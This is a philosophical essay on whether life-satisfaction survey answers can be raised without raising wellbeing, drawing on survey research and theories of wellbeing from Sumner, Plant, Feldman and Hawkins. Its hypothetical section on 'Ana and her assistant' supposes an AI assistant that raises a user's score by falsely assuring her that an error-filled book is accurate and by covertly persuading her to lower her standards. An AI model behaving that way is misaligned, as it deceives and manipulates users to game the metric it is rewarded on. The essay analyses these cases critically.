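# Can a Life-Satisfaction Report Be Manipulated Without Changing Wellbeing?

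## What a life-satisfaction report is and where influence can enter

A life-satisfaction report is the number a person gives when asked how satisfied they are with their life, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. Economists and statistical offices treat these numbers as a measure of wellbeing, meaning how well a person's life is going for that person. The question is attractive because it takes a few seconds and lets people judge their own lives. But many things other than a person's life can affect their answer, so someone who wanted high numbers might try to influence the answers directly. Whether they could do so without making the person better off depends partly on how people arrive at an answer, which psychologists study, and partly on what wellbeing is, which philosophers dispute.

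### The questions and their users

*Core and extended survey modules* (2025), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives a standard wording for official surveys, "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" Respondents answer from 0, "not at all satisfied", to 10, "completely satisfied", and decide for themselves what the numbers in between mean. The OECD tells interviewers that the question is meant to get a considered evaluation, not the mood of the moment. It recommends asking the question near the start of a survey, and never straight after questions that stir strong feelings or suggest a way of reading it, such as questions about health or household finances. This advice makes sense only if a question's setting can change the answer, which is called a context effect.

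The other common question is the Cantril ladder, named after the psychologist Hadley Cantril. The interviewer asks people to picture a ladder with steps numbered from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best, and to say which step they stand on now. The annual World Happiness Report ranks countries by their average answer over three years, using answers that the polling company Gallup collects from more than 100,000 people a year. Gallup reports that Costa Rica came fourth in the 2026 ranking, the highest place any Latin American country has reached.

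Close to 90% of OECD countries were collecting life-satisfaction data in national household surveys by 2023, according to the OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025). Some governments also use such measures when they set budgets or weigh the costs and benefits of a policy.

The two questions sometimes rank countries differently. *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* (2025) compares them in the Global Flourishing Study, a 2023 survey in which the same people in 22 countries answered both. The correlation between the two country rankings was a little below 0.6. Egypt came near the top on satisfaction and near the bottom on the ladder, although interviewers had told respondents to keep the ladder in mind when they rated their satisfaction. In Gallup's surveys of 2007 to 2010 the correlation was 0.92, so the wording cannot be the whole explanation. The Egyptians' lives did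 not change between the two questions, so the gap must come from what each question brought to mind or from how people turned their judgment into a number. In an experiment with 1,500 British adults, which Lund University describes, the ladder often made people think of wealth and power, which gives some support to the first possibility.

### From a life to a number

In *A critique of the econometrics of happiness*, the economist Barrington-Leigh (2018) lists what a respondent must do in the few seconds before answering. She must recall the criteria that matter to her, gather evidence on each, weigh and add up the evidence, and express the result on a somewhat arbitrary scale. Dividing the process a little differently makes it easier to see where an outsider could interfere. The parts are circumstances, standards, standing evaluation, occasion judgment, scale use and finally the number.

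Circumstances are the facts of a person's life, such as their health, work and friendships. These facts affect the person's evaluation only through their beliefs about them, which may be false. Standards are what a person considers important in their life and how much of it they consider enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011) points out that a person's values may leave largely open how good a life must be to be good enough, so one person could reasonably accept a two out of ten while another requires a nine.

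A person may draw on their beliefs and standards to form a standing evaluation, a view of their life that they hold over time, whether or not anyone asks. The occasion judgment is the verdict they form when asked. The two can differ. The same encyclopedia entry gives the example of someone who feels highly satisfied with life after a funeral and dissatisfied after a school reunion, without being mistaken either time. Psychologists disagree about how far most people have a standing evaluation, rather than forming a verdict on the spot.

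Scale use is how a person turns a verdict into a number, for instance what they take an 8 to mean. Economists write this step as a function. In *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022) the response is R = r(H), where H is the person's underlying satisfaction and r, the reporting function, is unknown except that it increases: more satisfaction never produces a lower number. The single letter H hides most of the steps above. Spelled out, they look like this:

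- E = e(B, S): the standing evaluation E depends on what the person believes about their circumstances, B, and on their standards, S.
- J = j(E, K): the occasion judgment J depends on the standing evaluation and on the setting of the question, K.
- R = r(J): the number R depends on the occasion judgment and on scale use, r.

Someone with no standing evaluation would go straight from B, S and K to J.

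There is decent evidence that r differs from person to person. In Canadian survey data, Barrington-Leigh found that answers bunch at 0, 5 and 10, and that the bunching shrinks as education rises, which suggests that people who are less at ease with numbers simplify the scale. A person's r can also shift over time. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a patient who rates chronic back pain at 5, where 10 is the worst pain imaginable. The patient then suffers renal colic, learns what a 10 can be like, and rates the same back pain at 3.

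*Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2025) reports experiments suggesting that many respondents space the numbers evenly or nearly so. This is reassuring about the distances between the numbers, but a person who spaces them evenly could still be persuaded that a different number fits their life.

### Causing wellbeing and constituting it

Philosophers use "wellbeing" to mean what is ultimately good for a person, as opposed to what is useful for getting something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes them as asking what constitutes wellbeing. This is easily confused with the separate question of what causes it.

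In a football match, winning consists in scoring more goals than the other side. Hard training may cause a team to win, but it is not what winning consists in. The scoreboard records the goals but neither causes nor constitutes the win, so someone at the controls could change the displayed score without changing the match.

A life-satisfaction report is meant to indicate wellbeing, as a scoreboard indicates the score. But philosophers disagree about what wellbeing is, whereas everyone agrees on what counts as winning in football. For example, some hold that a good friendship is itself part of a good life, while others think it is valuable only because friends tend to make life pleasant. Similarly, a person's evaluation of their own life might be what wellbeing is, or it might be another indicator of wellbeing that usually matches the report.

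### Report-only influence

An influence is report-only if it changes a person's life-satisfaction report but not their wellbeing, according to a stated theory of wellbeing. Suppose that without the influence a person would give the number R₀ and have wellbeing W₀, and that with it they give R₁ and have W₁. The influence is report-only if R₁ differs from R₀ while W₁ equals W₀. This compares the person with how they would have been without the influence, not with how they were earlier. Many influences will be mixed, raising the number a lot and wellbeing a little.

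The definition looks complete, but nobody can apply it yet. R is there on the page for anyone to read, whereas W has no value until someone says what wellbeing is. These are the main candidates:

- According to life-satisfaction theory, wellbeing consists in a person's favorable evaluation of their own life.
- The philosopher L. W. Sumner restricts that theory with an authenticity condition: an evaluation counts toward wellbeing only if it is informed and autonomous.
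- According to hedonism, wellbeing consists in the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience.
- According to desire theory, it consists in getting what one wants, and in really getting it: as the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020) puts the point, someone may want to have climbed Everest, which is more than believing that they have.
- According to objective-list theory, some things, such as friendship or knowledge, are good for a person whatever they think of them.

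Suppose a man comes to see his life as a success, with good reason and by his own standards, but feels no better day to day. Whether he is better off depends on what wellbeing is. He is better off if wellbeing consists in his evaluation of his life, but not if it consists in pleasant experience. In the second case, whoever changed his mind changed his report without changing his wellbeing.

Health researchers face a closely related problem called response shift. Vanier and colleagues propose that it occurs when change in what researchers meant to measure does not fully explain the change in people's answers. It seems to be common. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues, 2023) found that 130 of 150 studies had detected it, though the effects were mostly modest. But researchers can apply the definition only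 if they have already decided what the questionnaire is supposed to measure. That is easy enough for back pain, but harder for another example from Vanier and colleagues, in which a car crash leaves a person with a lasting disability and relationships come to matter more to them than physical functioning. If that person's rating of their quality of life recovers, it is unclear whether their quality of life has recovered or only the rating.

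*Pooling Time Series Based on Slightly Different Questions About the Same Topic* reports that the US National Research Council distinguished between true changes in how people assess their lives as they adapt to new circumstances and errors that arise when people recalibrate the scale. This distinction is sensible for measuring people's assessments, but a hedonist would draw the line elsewhere.

The main users of the numbers also don't share a theory of wellbeing. The World Happiness Report team define wellbeing as the quality of a life as the person experiences it, and they hold that health, wealth and relationships are good because they help people to feel good. This view is close to hedonism, and under it the ladder answer is at best evidence of wellbeing. The OECD treats people's evaluations of their lives as one component of wellbeing, alongside income, health, knowledge and safety,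 which is more like an objective-list theory. An influence that changes only the report under one organisation's definition might also change wellbeing under the other's.

### Ana and her assistant

Ana is an imaginary user of an AI assistant that asks her the satisfaction question once a month. The assistant's developer counts a higher answer as a success. Ana has a steady job, she has written a short history of her town, and a year ago she fell out with her oldest friend. Left to herself, she would answer 6. Each of the following would raise her answer to 8.

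(a) The assistant praises a piece of her work and immediately asks the life-satisfaction question. The praise makes her judge her life more favorably in the moment, but her longer-term view of it doesn't change, and the next morning she would say 6 again.

(b) The assistant tells her that people in her position usually answer 8. She thinks of her life just as she did before, and now takes 8 to be the number for a life like hers. (Someone else might hear the remark as news about how well other people are doing, and start to judge their own life by comparison. Ana does not.)

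(c) Over several weeks, the assistant persuades her to judge her life by lower standards. She used to think a good life needed a close friend and work to be proud of, but she comes to think good health and a steady income are enough.

(d) Ana cares a lot about whether her town history is accurate. It contains serious errors, but the assistant assures her that it is accurate. She believes this and thinks better of her life because of it.

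(e) The assistant helps her write to her old friend. The two of them meet, talk it through, and are friends again.

| Case | Where the influence enters | What stays as it was |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Question right after praise | Occasion judgment, through the setting K | Standards and standing evaluation |
| (b) "People like you say 8" | Scale use, r | Every verdict she forms about her life |
| (c) Lower standards | Standards, S | The circumstances she is judging |
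| (d) False reassurance | Standing evaluation, through a false belief in B | Her standards, and the errors in the book |
| (e) Repaired friendship | Circumstances, and through them B | Her standards and her scale use |

A survey designer can address (a) and (b) by asking the question early, in a neutral setting and with fixed labels at the ends of the scale, as the OECD recommends. This removes the praise and the hint about other people's answers. These precautions don't help with (c), (d) or (e), because in those cases Ana's standing evaluation has itself risen, and she would answer 8 however carefully the interviewer asked.

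## Life-satisfaction theory: the person's own verdict settles the matter

In the unrestricted form of life-satisfaction theory, wellbeing consists in a person's favorable evaluation of their own life, so Ana is doing well exactly to the extent that she judges her life to be going well. This is so even if her beliefs are false, her standards are low, and she picked up both from someone with a motive for giving them to her. L. W. Sumner, the theory's leading defender, excludes some of these verdicts with his authenticity condition. The unrestricted version is still worth examining because it is the strongest form of the idea that people are the authorities on their own lives.

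In *Can I get a little less life satisfaction, please?*, the philosopher Michael Plant (2025) observes that philosophers rarely discuss the theory when they write about wellbeing, while some social scientists rely on a very similar view. He quotes one research team that favors life satisfaction as the measure of wellbeing because it is "democratic", meaning that people assess their lives by what they themselves consider important. The UK Treasury has approved appraising policies by their effects on wellbeing, with life satisfaction as the main measure.

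### Why the person might be the authority

A theory of wellbeing has to say what wellbeing consists in and explain why that thing is good for the person. Plant argues that life-satisfaction theorists can't explain the value of a favorable evaluation by saying that being satisfied feels good. Other pleasant experiences should then be good for the same reason, and the theory becomes hedonism. So the evaluation must matter as a judgment. The philosophical literature's explanation for why it matters is subjectivism, the view that each person decides what makes their own life go well.

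The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects subjectivism with the liberal ideal that I decide how well my life is going for me, and gives the example of a suffering artist who doesn't much value feeling good and wholeheartedly affirms her life. Daniel Haybron, a philosopher who rejects the theory but describes its appeal well, imagines philosophers who are chronically low in spirits but see their work as worthwhile, and small-town residents who lead pleasant lives but long for the city. Telling the philosophers that they are doing badly, or the residents that they are doing well, would mean overruling them about their own lives, and it is hard to see what would give anyone the right to do that.

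Another attraction of the theory is that people can judge their lives as a whole. Many people think that a happy ending counts for more than a happy middle, which a running total of good moments would not reflect. In the encyclopedia entry, this point is about happiness, understood as a state of mind, but it applies equally well to wellbeing.

The Happier Lives Institute's *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025) adds another argument. Mental states plausibly include feeling, wanting and thinking. Hedonism makes feeling central and desire theory makes wanting central, which leaves room for a theory that makes thinking central. This is weak support, since a gap in a classification may have nothing to fill it. The case for life-satisfaction theory rests mostly on the person's authority to judge their own life.

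### What the theory implies for Ana

Suppose for now that the relevant evaluation is Ana's standing evaluation, so W = E. An influence is then report-only if it changes the number she gives but not her standing evaluation.

Ana's report can change while her wellbeing stays the same. She might say 8 because she thinks a high number will please the assistant, or mean to type 6 and hit the wrong key. In case (b), she reports honestly and types correctly, but the remark about other people's answers has changed how she uses the scale. So even the theory that gives the most weight to people's verdicts does not make their reports infallible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that sincere reports of happiness could be immune to error only on a quite specific view, that people count as happy if they are disposed to judge that they are satisfied with their lives, and only if they also understand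 the question that way.

In case (c) the assistant persuades Ana to judge her life by lower standards, and the theory implies that she is better off. The natural objection, that she has merely settled for less, depends on her old standards, which she no longer holds. The implication is also sometimes welcome. Someone who gives up the ambition to be a concert pianist and comes to think that teaching the piano is a fine way to spend a life has also lowered a standard, and many of us would be glad for them.

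The false reassurance about her town history, case (d), also makes her better off, because she thinks better of her life and the theory doesn't require her to be right. The repaired friendship in case (e) benefits her too, but only because she knows about it and it improves her view of her life. If these three influences raise her standing evaluation by the same amount, they are equally good for her while the increase lasts. The increase from the false reassurance may not last, since a reader could write in and point out the errors. Apart from such risks, an assistant whose only goal was Ana's wellbeing would have no reason to prefer repairing the friendship, which takes more work and could go wrong.

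### Which verdict counts

In case (a), where praise comes just before the question, Ana's standing evaluation and her occasion judgment differ. If her wellbeing is her standing evaluation, the praise has changed her report without changing her wellbeing. If it is her occasion judgment, the praise has made her better off, but her wellbeing returns to its earlier level by the next morning.

The occasion judgment is an odd candidate for what wellbeing consists in. If wellbeing were that judgment, a funeral could raise someone's wellbeing and a school reunion could lower it again, without the person learning anything new about their life. Worse, people form occasion judgments only when something prompts them to, so Ana would have no wellbeing for most of the month, and the assistant would create it by asking about it.

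A standing evaluation avoids both problems if people have one. *What do Subjective Well-Being Judgments Mean?* gives some reason to think they do. People's answers are fairly stable over time, and people probably think about their lives often enough that a survey question may ask for a judgment they have already made. But this can't be true of everyone, and the philosopher Fred Feldman poses a dilemma about people who never ask themselves the question.

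*An improved whole life satisfaction theory of happiness?* (Feldman 2019) presents a dilemma for life-satisfaction theories of happiness that also applies to those of wellbeing. If the theory requires an actual judgment, then a cheerful, unreflective person who has never considered their life as a whole can't be happy, which seems false. If it requires only a hypothetical judgment, the one the person would make if they considered the matter, then it can count some unreflective people as happy, but not Timmy, who loves parties and never thinks about deep questions. If he did think about his life, he would be dismayed and decide that he had wasted it. The hypothetical theory therefore implies that Timmy isn't happy, when in fact he is.

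Suikkanen (2011), in *An improved whole life satisfaction theory of happiness*, explains that the theory goes wrong because it evaluates a life by what the person would think of it if they reflected, but reflecting would change the life. Philosophers call this mistake the conditional fallacy. Another of Feldman's characters is a philosopher absorbed in her work. If someone interrupted her to ask how her life was going, she would be annoyed and would judge it harshly as a result. Her answer would describe the interrupted life rather than the uninterrupted one we wanted to know about.

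A defender can weaken the dilemma by pointing out that people hold views without attending to them. Ana doesn't stop believing that she has a steady job when she falls asleep, and her evaluation of her life can persist in the same way. This reply works for the absorbed philosopher if she has ever formed a view of her life, but not for Timmy, who never has. Suikkanen mentions that a theorist of happiness could accept that Timmy is not happy in the relevant sense, and add that he has plenty of pleasure and a high level of wellbeing. Someone who thinks that wellbeing itself consists in the verdict can't say this, because on that view Timmy can't have a high level of wellbeing without having made a verdict.

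Ana's case is also a problem for the hypothetical version, which relies on what she would say if asked. She would say 8 just after praise and 6 the next morning. The theorist has to specify a setting for the question, and Ana's own verdict can't settle which setting is right, since it differs between them.

Suikkanen tries to repair the hypothetical theory by giving the judgment to an informed and rational counterpart of the person. He borrows the idea from Michael Smith's work on what makes an action desirable. For example, a squash player who has just lost might be so angry that he would hit his opponent if he went over to shake hands. A perfectly rational version of him would shake hands calmly, but it doesn't follow that he should try. We should ask instead what the rational version would want the angry one to do, which is presumably to stay away. Similarly, Timmy's counterpart knows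 what Timmy likes, draws up an ideal life-plan for him, and judges how closely his actual life matches it. The counterpart sees that Timmy does best by living spontaneously, and so judges that his life is going to plan, without Timmy having to reflect.

Feldman replies by asking whether the plan must be possible. If it may contain only what is still possible, then the best plan for a man dying from decades of smoking includes those decades. His life matches the plan closely, so he counts as very happy even though he is miserable. Allowing anything that was possible at some earlier time would fix this case, but not the case of a man whose misery comes from a condition he was born with. If the plan may include the impossible, it will contain pills that make people healthier and wiser than any human can be, and the life of a perfectly content man who is as healthy and wise as humans get will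 fall far short of it. A defender might find a standard of possibility that avoids these results. But Feldman also remarks that nobody in the revised theory need be satisfied with any life, and this seems to me the deeper problem, or at least the more relevant one for Ana. In a later paper Suikkanen describes the idealised person as a theoretical construct, and if that construct's verdict determines how well Ana is doing, she is no longer the authority on her own wellbeing.

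Infants and nearly all animals seem unable to evaluate their lives at all. Plant points out that, on this theory, a man who set fire to his dog would not make the dog worse off. Asking how the dog would judge its life if it could doesn't help much, since a dog with that ability would be a very different creature, and one could ask the same question about things that have no wellbeing, such as Mount Everest.

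### Adding up a life and calling it good enough

Heathwood (2022), who defends a rival, desire-based theory of happiness, finds both Feldman's and Haybron's criticisms persuasive. Haybron has doubts even about people who do evaluate their lives. Ana, for example, has a job, a book and a broken friendship, and her values may not determine how much local history makes up for a lost friend. In a passage that Plant quotes, Haybron concludes that any overall judgment is "bound to be substantially arbitrary". A person looking over the same ups and downs might have no more reason to rate their life four out of ten than seven.

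Plant rejects the theory but thinks this objection fails. If people are the authorities on how their lives are going, they may add things up however they like, and the lack of a correct procedure is part of the theory's appeal. This is a fair defense of the theory's consistency, but it also makes people's verdicts very easy to influence. If a four and a seven are equally faithful to what Ana cares about, the assistant could move her from a four to a seven by suggesting another way to add things up, without telling her anything false or changing what she cares about. Under the theory, this would be a large improvement in her wellbeing.

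Haybron also objects that satisfaction concerns whether a life is good enough, which is different from how good it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a cancer patient who is more satisfied with his life than he was before the diagnosis, because he now puts more weight on gratitude and fortitude. He may still believe that he is worse off. Similarly, people in one country might be satisfied with anything short of agony, while people in another have such high standards that they are dissatisfied despite having more of what they care about.

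Plant considers three versions of the complaint. The first is that people don't know where to set the bar, and he again answers that they may set it where they like. The second is that people treat the question as pass or fail. The evidence is against this, because about 96% to 99% of people respond when surveys ask the question on a scale from 0 to 10, and how dissatisfied people say they are with their jobs helps to predict whether they will leave. The third is that someone could find their life satisfactory while thinking it is going badly. Plant replies that, on the theory, this person contradicts themselves.

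These answers are less convincing than his reply about arbitrariness. The survey evidence shows that people can give informative graded answers, but not whether they are grading how good their lives are or how content they are to accept them. The cancer patient also doesn't seem to contradict himself, since "My life is worse than it was" and "I'm more at peace with my life than I was" can both be true. The theorist therefore has to choose which judgment wellbeing consists in. If it is the patient's judgment of how good his life is, then a nurse who encourages him to be grateful might raise his sincere answer to the satisfaction question without changing his wellbeing. If it is his satisfaction, he is better off than before the diagnosis even though he denies it, which is awkward for a theory whose main attraction is that it defers to people about their own lives.

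### Changing one's mind

Plant's own main objection starts from a case he calls Philosopher, King. Yesterday you decided that all that matters in your life is having studied some philosophy. You have studied some, so you concluded your life could not be going better. Today you decide that all that matters is being King of England. You are not, so you conclude your life could not be going worse. On the unrestricted theory you were right both times, so your wellbeing has fallen from the maximum to the minimum overnight, although only your opinion about what matters has changed.

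Plant calls this problem whimsicality: a person's wellbeing can change by any amount and for any reason, as long as their opinion of their life does. It seems to follow that anyone could have a perfect life just by deciding that they do, without finding a better job or falling in love. Hedonism and objective-list theories don't have this consequence, since wishing to be happy doesn't make people happy, and wishing for friends doesn't give them the friendship that an objective-list theorist might require.

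An obvious objection is that people don't behave like this. Plant answers that a theory of what wellbeing consists in must also be right about imaginary cases. He adds that people ought to behave like this if the theory were true. Even someone who doubts the theory should decide that their life is going superbly, since doing so takes little effort and might raise their wellbeing.

I think this last step is too quick, because evaluating one's life is at least partly a matter of belief, and people can rarely believe something just by deciding to. You can announce that only kingship matters, but you will probably go on caring about your children. Still, the objection requires only that Ana's verdict can change a lot while the rest of her life stays the same, whether she or someone else changes it. She may be unable to lower her standards by deciding to, but the assistant lowers them for her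 over several weeks.

Plant allows that a subjectivist can limit which verdicts count by imposing rules about how people reason, for instance that nobody may rest their verdict on a contradiction. He is willing to treat Sumner's authenticity condition as such a rule. But these rules leave people free to choose what matters to them, so someone could reason impeccably from the premise that their life goes well if Paris is the capital of France. To exclude that premise, the theorist would have to say that some things are the wrong things to care about, and the person would no longer be the authority on their own wellbeing. Plant compares this to Henry Ford's supposed offer of a car in any color, so long as it was black.

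A more promising rule is that you must sincerely believe something matters to you, not just wish or declare that it does. This rules out the most frivolous changes of mind, but Plant thinks it creates two difficulties. First, someone might sincerely believe that their life is going well because Paris is the capital of France, and their sincerity hardly makes this more plausible. Second, people can have beliefs they want to be rid of. Plant imagines a gay man from a deeply religious family who can't shake the conviction that his relationships are wrong, though he wishes he could. By the sincerity rule his life is going badly, yet he seems like exactly the sort of person who should be able to conclude that it is going well. Plant asks in what sense the man is in charge if his deep convictions are authoritative. If his considered wishes are authoritative instead, the problem of whimsical changes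 of mind returns.

A subjectivist can reasonably answer the question about who is in charge by distinguishing having the last word on something from being able to choose it. I have the last word on whether I find a joke funny, but I can't find it funny on request. So she could say that the man's convictions settle how his life is going even though he didn't choose them. But she can't easily say that this is good news for him, or that it respects his point of view, when he wishes to be free of those convictions. A sincerity rule also doesn't help with case (c), because by the end of the assistant's campaign Ana sincerely believes that good health and a steady income are enough.

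Plant traces the whole difficulty to a question adapted from Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. Is my life going well because I judge that it is, or do I judge that it is going well because it is? An unrestricted life-satisfaction theorist has to give the first answer. Plant prefers the second, and compares wellbeing with height: I should think I am tall because I am tall, and thinking so doesn't make me taller.

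The comparison does not settle the matter, since some facts do depend on what a person thinks. If Ana comes to prefer a different song to all others, that song is her favorite, and nobody can tell her she is wrong. The dispute is over whether wellbeing is more like height or more like having a favorite song. Philosopher, King is good evidence that it is not entirely like having a favorite song, at least for those of us who cannot believe that the man's life collapsed overnight.

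But accepting Plant's answer would leave open how to judge some changes in Ana's verdict. As he describes it, people judge their lives against ideas they already have about what makes those lives go well. Those ideas could still be Ana's own, in which case her life goes well to the extent that it actually meets her standards. This is close to a desire theory, and Plant argues that life-satisfaction theory really is one. The false reassurance in case (d) would then do her no good, because her book is full of errors whatever she believes about it. Lowering her standards in case (c) might make her better off, because her life as it is would meet them. Anyone who denies this has to find fault with how she came by her new standards, or else hold that a close friend is good for her whether or not she thinks so.

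## Restricted life-satisfaction theory: only informed and autonomous verdicts count

Sumner agrees that wellbeing depends on a person's own view of their life, but he doesn't count every such view. In his 1996 book, *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics*, he argues that wellbeing consists in authentic happiness. By happiness he means satisfaction with one's life. Hawkins's *Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem* explains that this satisfaction includes both a judgment that life measures up to one's standards and a feeling of fulfillment. It is authentic if it is informed and autonomous. A settled and sincere verdict can fail to meet these conditions, so Ana could sincerely report a higher number without being better off.

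Sumner applies the information and autonomy conditions only to those who could meet them. As Petersen (2008) points out in *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?*, small children and animals have wellbeing on this theory as long as they can enjoy things and suffer. Sumner can therefore say that a man who sets fire to his dog makes the dog worse off, although wellbeing then has a different basis in dogs than in adult humans.

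### The information condition

Suppose a woman is content with her life largely because she believes that her husband adores her, but he has been unfaithful for years. On the unrestricted theory, she is doing as well as she thinks. *Philosophical taxonomies of well-being* uses a similar case to explain how the authentic-happiness theory differs. On that theory, the woman is happy but lacks wellbeing.

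In *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure*, an article that predates the full theory, Sumner (1992) gives a reason why the affair could matter even if she never finds out. People are hurt and angry when they learn that an achievement of theirs, or someone's feelings for them, was a sham. Sumner thinks the natural explanation is that they cared about how things were as well as how things seemed. A theory that respects people's concerns has to respect their concern for how things were.

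The condition allows some false beliefs. It covers only the parts of life that clearly matter to the person, and she is informed enough if learning more would not change her evaluation. Petersen discusses a businessman who dies happy, unaware that his wife cheated on him, his children were nice to him because they wanted to borrow the car, and his partner was embezzling from the firm. If someone had told him, he might have said that his life had gone badly all along. But he might also have said that it was great anyway, and Sumner would accept that answer. So we would need to know whether the woman would mind before concluding that she lacks wellbeing.

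Ana would mind about the errors in her town history. In case (d), then, the truth would make her think less well of her life, and the evaluation behind her 8 is not authentic. It is less obvious how well she is doing instead. If an uninformed verdict gave her no wellbeing at all, one false belief about a book would cancel out her job and everything else she is rightly pleased with. A more sensible reading is that her wellbeing matches the evaluation she would make if she knew the facts. Call this E*, and suppose she would report it as a 5. The book contains the same errors whether or not the assistant vouches for it, so E* is the same with the reassurance and without it. The assistant has raised R from 6 to 8 and left W unchanged, which makes the influence report-only. (Her original 6 was also a little too high, since she didn't know about the errors then either.)

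Sumner also mentions that inauthentic happiness may contribute to wellbeing, but less than authentic happiness does. The reassurance would then be a mixed influence, with a large effect on Ana's life-satisfaction score and a small effect on her wellbeing.

The same lie could benefit someone else. A man who wrote a town history for the pleasure of visiting archives might laugh at the errors and think no less of his life, and his satisfaction would count in full. Whether the lie's influence is report-only therefore depends on how the person would react to the truth, which nobody can observe while he still believes the lie. Petersen complains that on Sumner's account none of us knows whether our lives contain wellbeing. This is a serious difficulty for applying the theory to questionnaire answers, but it isn't a strong objection to the theory as an account of what wellbeing is, since people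 can be wrong about how well they are doing.

### Objections to the information condition

Petersen suspects that the story of the businessman persuades people for the wrong reasons. In real life such a deception would probably come out and make him miserable, and people may find it hard to set that aside. The story also leaves out whether he would want to know. If he would rather keep his illusions, it seems less clear that his contentment is worthless to him. Sumner himself notes that people sometimes choose a comfortable delusion. He could reply that what matters is how the man would judge his life if he knew, whether or not he would choose to know. But that judgment and that choice are both part of the man's point of view, and it isn't clear why either should take priority in a theory based on that point of view.

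Another of Petersen's cases involves a false belief that makes life seem worse. A stranger points a gun at your head and says he will shoot after counting to ten. You have never felt so bad. He reaches ten and walks away, and you never learn that the gun was a toy. Your misery rested on a false belief about something that mattered greatly to you, so Sumner's theory seems to imply that you were not badly off during the count. Petersen finds this unbelievable. Sumner can reply that most people who learned the gun was a toy would still call those ten seconds dreadful, and this informed verdict is the one that counts on his theory. This is only a partial answer, because it makes the badness of terror depend on what the victim would think about it later.

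Informed and autonomous verdicts can also conflict. Suppose Ana learns about the errors in March and decides that her contented winter was a sham. A year later she cares less about local history and decides that the winter was fine. She is informed and autonomous both times. Petersen observes that Sumner doesn't explain which assessment determines how well she was doing that winter. If the latest one always takes precedence, her past wellbeing will change with her opinions, which is Plant's problem of whimsicality again.

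Sumner could avoid some of this by setting a fixed standard of knowledge for every verdict. He considered a stricter condition, that the person's view of their life be justified, and rejected it. In a passage quoted in Tupa's *A Critique of Sumner's Account of Welfare* (2010), he objects that it would set how much falling short of ideal knowledge should matter to people, when "that is for them to decide". Bognar's *Authentic Happiness* (2010) distinguishes extreme from moderate subjectivism and argues that Sumner's account of authenticity leads him to the extreme kind. This fits the case of the businessman, whose own reaction determines whether the deception mattered.

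Tupa argues that Sumner's theory has several counterintuitive implications, and that Sumner's reasoning, followed through, supports a slightly but significantly different theory. In a note, Tupa endorses the view that a man who rapes a woman makes her worse off even if she never finds out. Sumner's 1992 article contains the principle that nothing can make a life better or worse unless it affects the person's experience, directly or indirectly. If the rape never affects the woman's experience, the principle implies that it did not lower her wellbeing. The information condition suggests that it did, because she would surely see her life differently if she knew. Most people will think the information condition gives the better answer, but then it is hard to see why Sumner should keep the principle about experience.

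### Adaptive preferences and the autonomy condition

Some people are satisfied with very little without being misinformed. In a passage that Hawkins quotes, the economist Amartya Sen describes the hopeless beggar, the landless laborer and the dominated housewife, who have had hard lives and learned to take pleasure in small mercies. If we measured their wellbeing by their happiness, we would underestimate what they have lost. Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for wants and standards that people form by adjusting to poor options.

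Hawkins adds detail to the case of the housewife. Food is short in her community, and women eat what the men and boys leave. She is undernourished, exhausted and often lonely. Her parents brought her up to believe that a woman should be subservient, and this belief doesn't rest on any correctable factual mistake, such as thinking that women are less intelligent. If she learned all about the healthier and freer lives that women lead elsewhere, she might well regard those lives as improper and judge her own as favorably as before. Her verdict would then meet the information condition.

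Sumner's explanation, which Petersen quotes at length, is that indoctrination or exploitation has lowered the standards of people like her, and that they have never had a chance to form their own values. This lets him discount their satisfaction without calling their values mistaken. He needs to be careful, though, because plenty of adaptation is harmless or even good, as it was for the failed concert pianist who came to love teaching. *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* describes a range of processes by which people adjust to their circumstances, and concludes that adaptation can be good or bad depending on the details.

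Sumner never commits himself to a full account of autonomy, but he thinks that the philosopher John Christman's is the most promising. Hawkins explains it as a test of how someone acquired a value:

- If she was able to reflect at the time, would she have resisted acquiring the value had she been paying attention to how it was happening?
- If the circumstances prevented reflection, would she have resisted had she been free of them and paying attention?

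The value is authentically hers only if she would not have resisted the process by which she acquired it. Christman has since put more weight on whether she would feel alienated from the value if she knew its history, because people sometimes acquire good values by bad means.

Under this test, case (c) depends on what the assistant did during those weeks. It may have told Ana openly that her standards seemed to be making her unhappy, given its reasons, mentioned the objections to them, and left her to talk it over with her sister. Or it may have brought the subject up when she was tired, reminded her of friendships that had ended badly, and praised her whenever she said she didn't need much. She could end up with the same standards and the same 8 either way. If the persuasion was open, she probably would not have resisted it, and she is better off. If it was sly, she probably would have resisted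 had she noticed, and the influence is report-only. Her wellbeing is then presumably what it would be by her old standards.

Even the open version is uncertain, because the developer counts a higher answer as a success and Ana may not know this. In Deepa Mehta's film *Water* (2005), which Hawkins discusses, Hindu widows in the 1930s live in poverty and isolation. One of them, Shakuntala, is shocked when a young man tells her that the rules widows live under have nothing to do with religious insight and exist to spare families the cost of keeping them. By the end, she is helping a seven-year-old widow escape. Learning whose interests a value serves can change someone's mind about it. Ana might likewise accept each of the assistant's arguments and still resist once she learned why she was hearing them. Christman's test therefore can't be applied until someone specifies how much Ana is supposed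 to know about the process, and in particular whether she knows what the developer rewards.

### The horizon problem

Hawkins compares the limits on what people can appreciate about their own lives to a horizon. Theories like Sumner's have to correct for these limits without overruling the person, and she doubts that they can. She calls this the horizon problem.

She argues in part that Christman's test misses some of the indoctrination it is meant to catch. Suppose the housewife's parents loved her, forbade her to speak to neighbors who treated women differently, and sent her to a school that taught subservience every day and punished girls who thought for themselves. Sumner and Christman would both call this oppressive. But a girl who trusted her parents and teachers might not have resisted, even if she had thought about what they were doing. We would resist one-sided teaching because we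 already value open inquiry, but nobody had taught her to value it.

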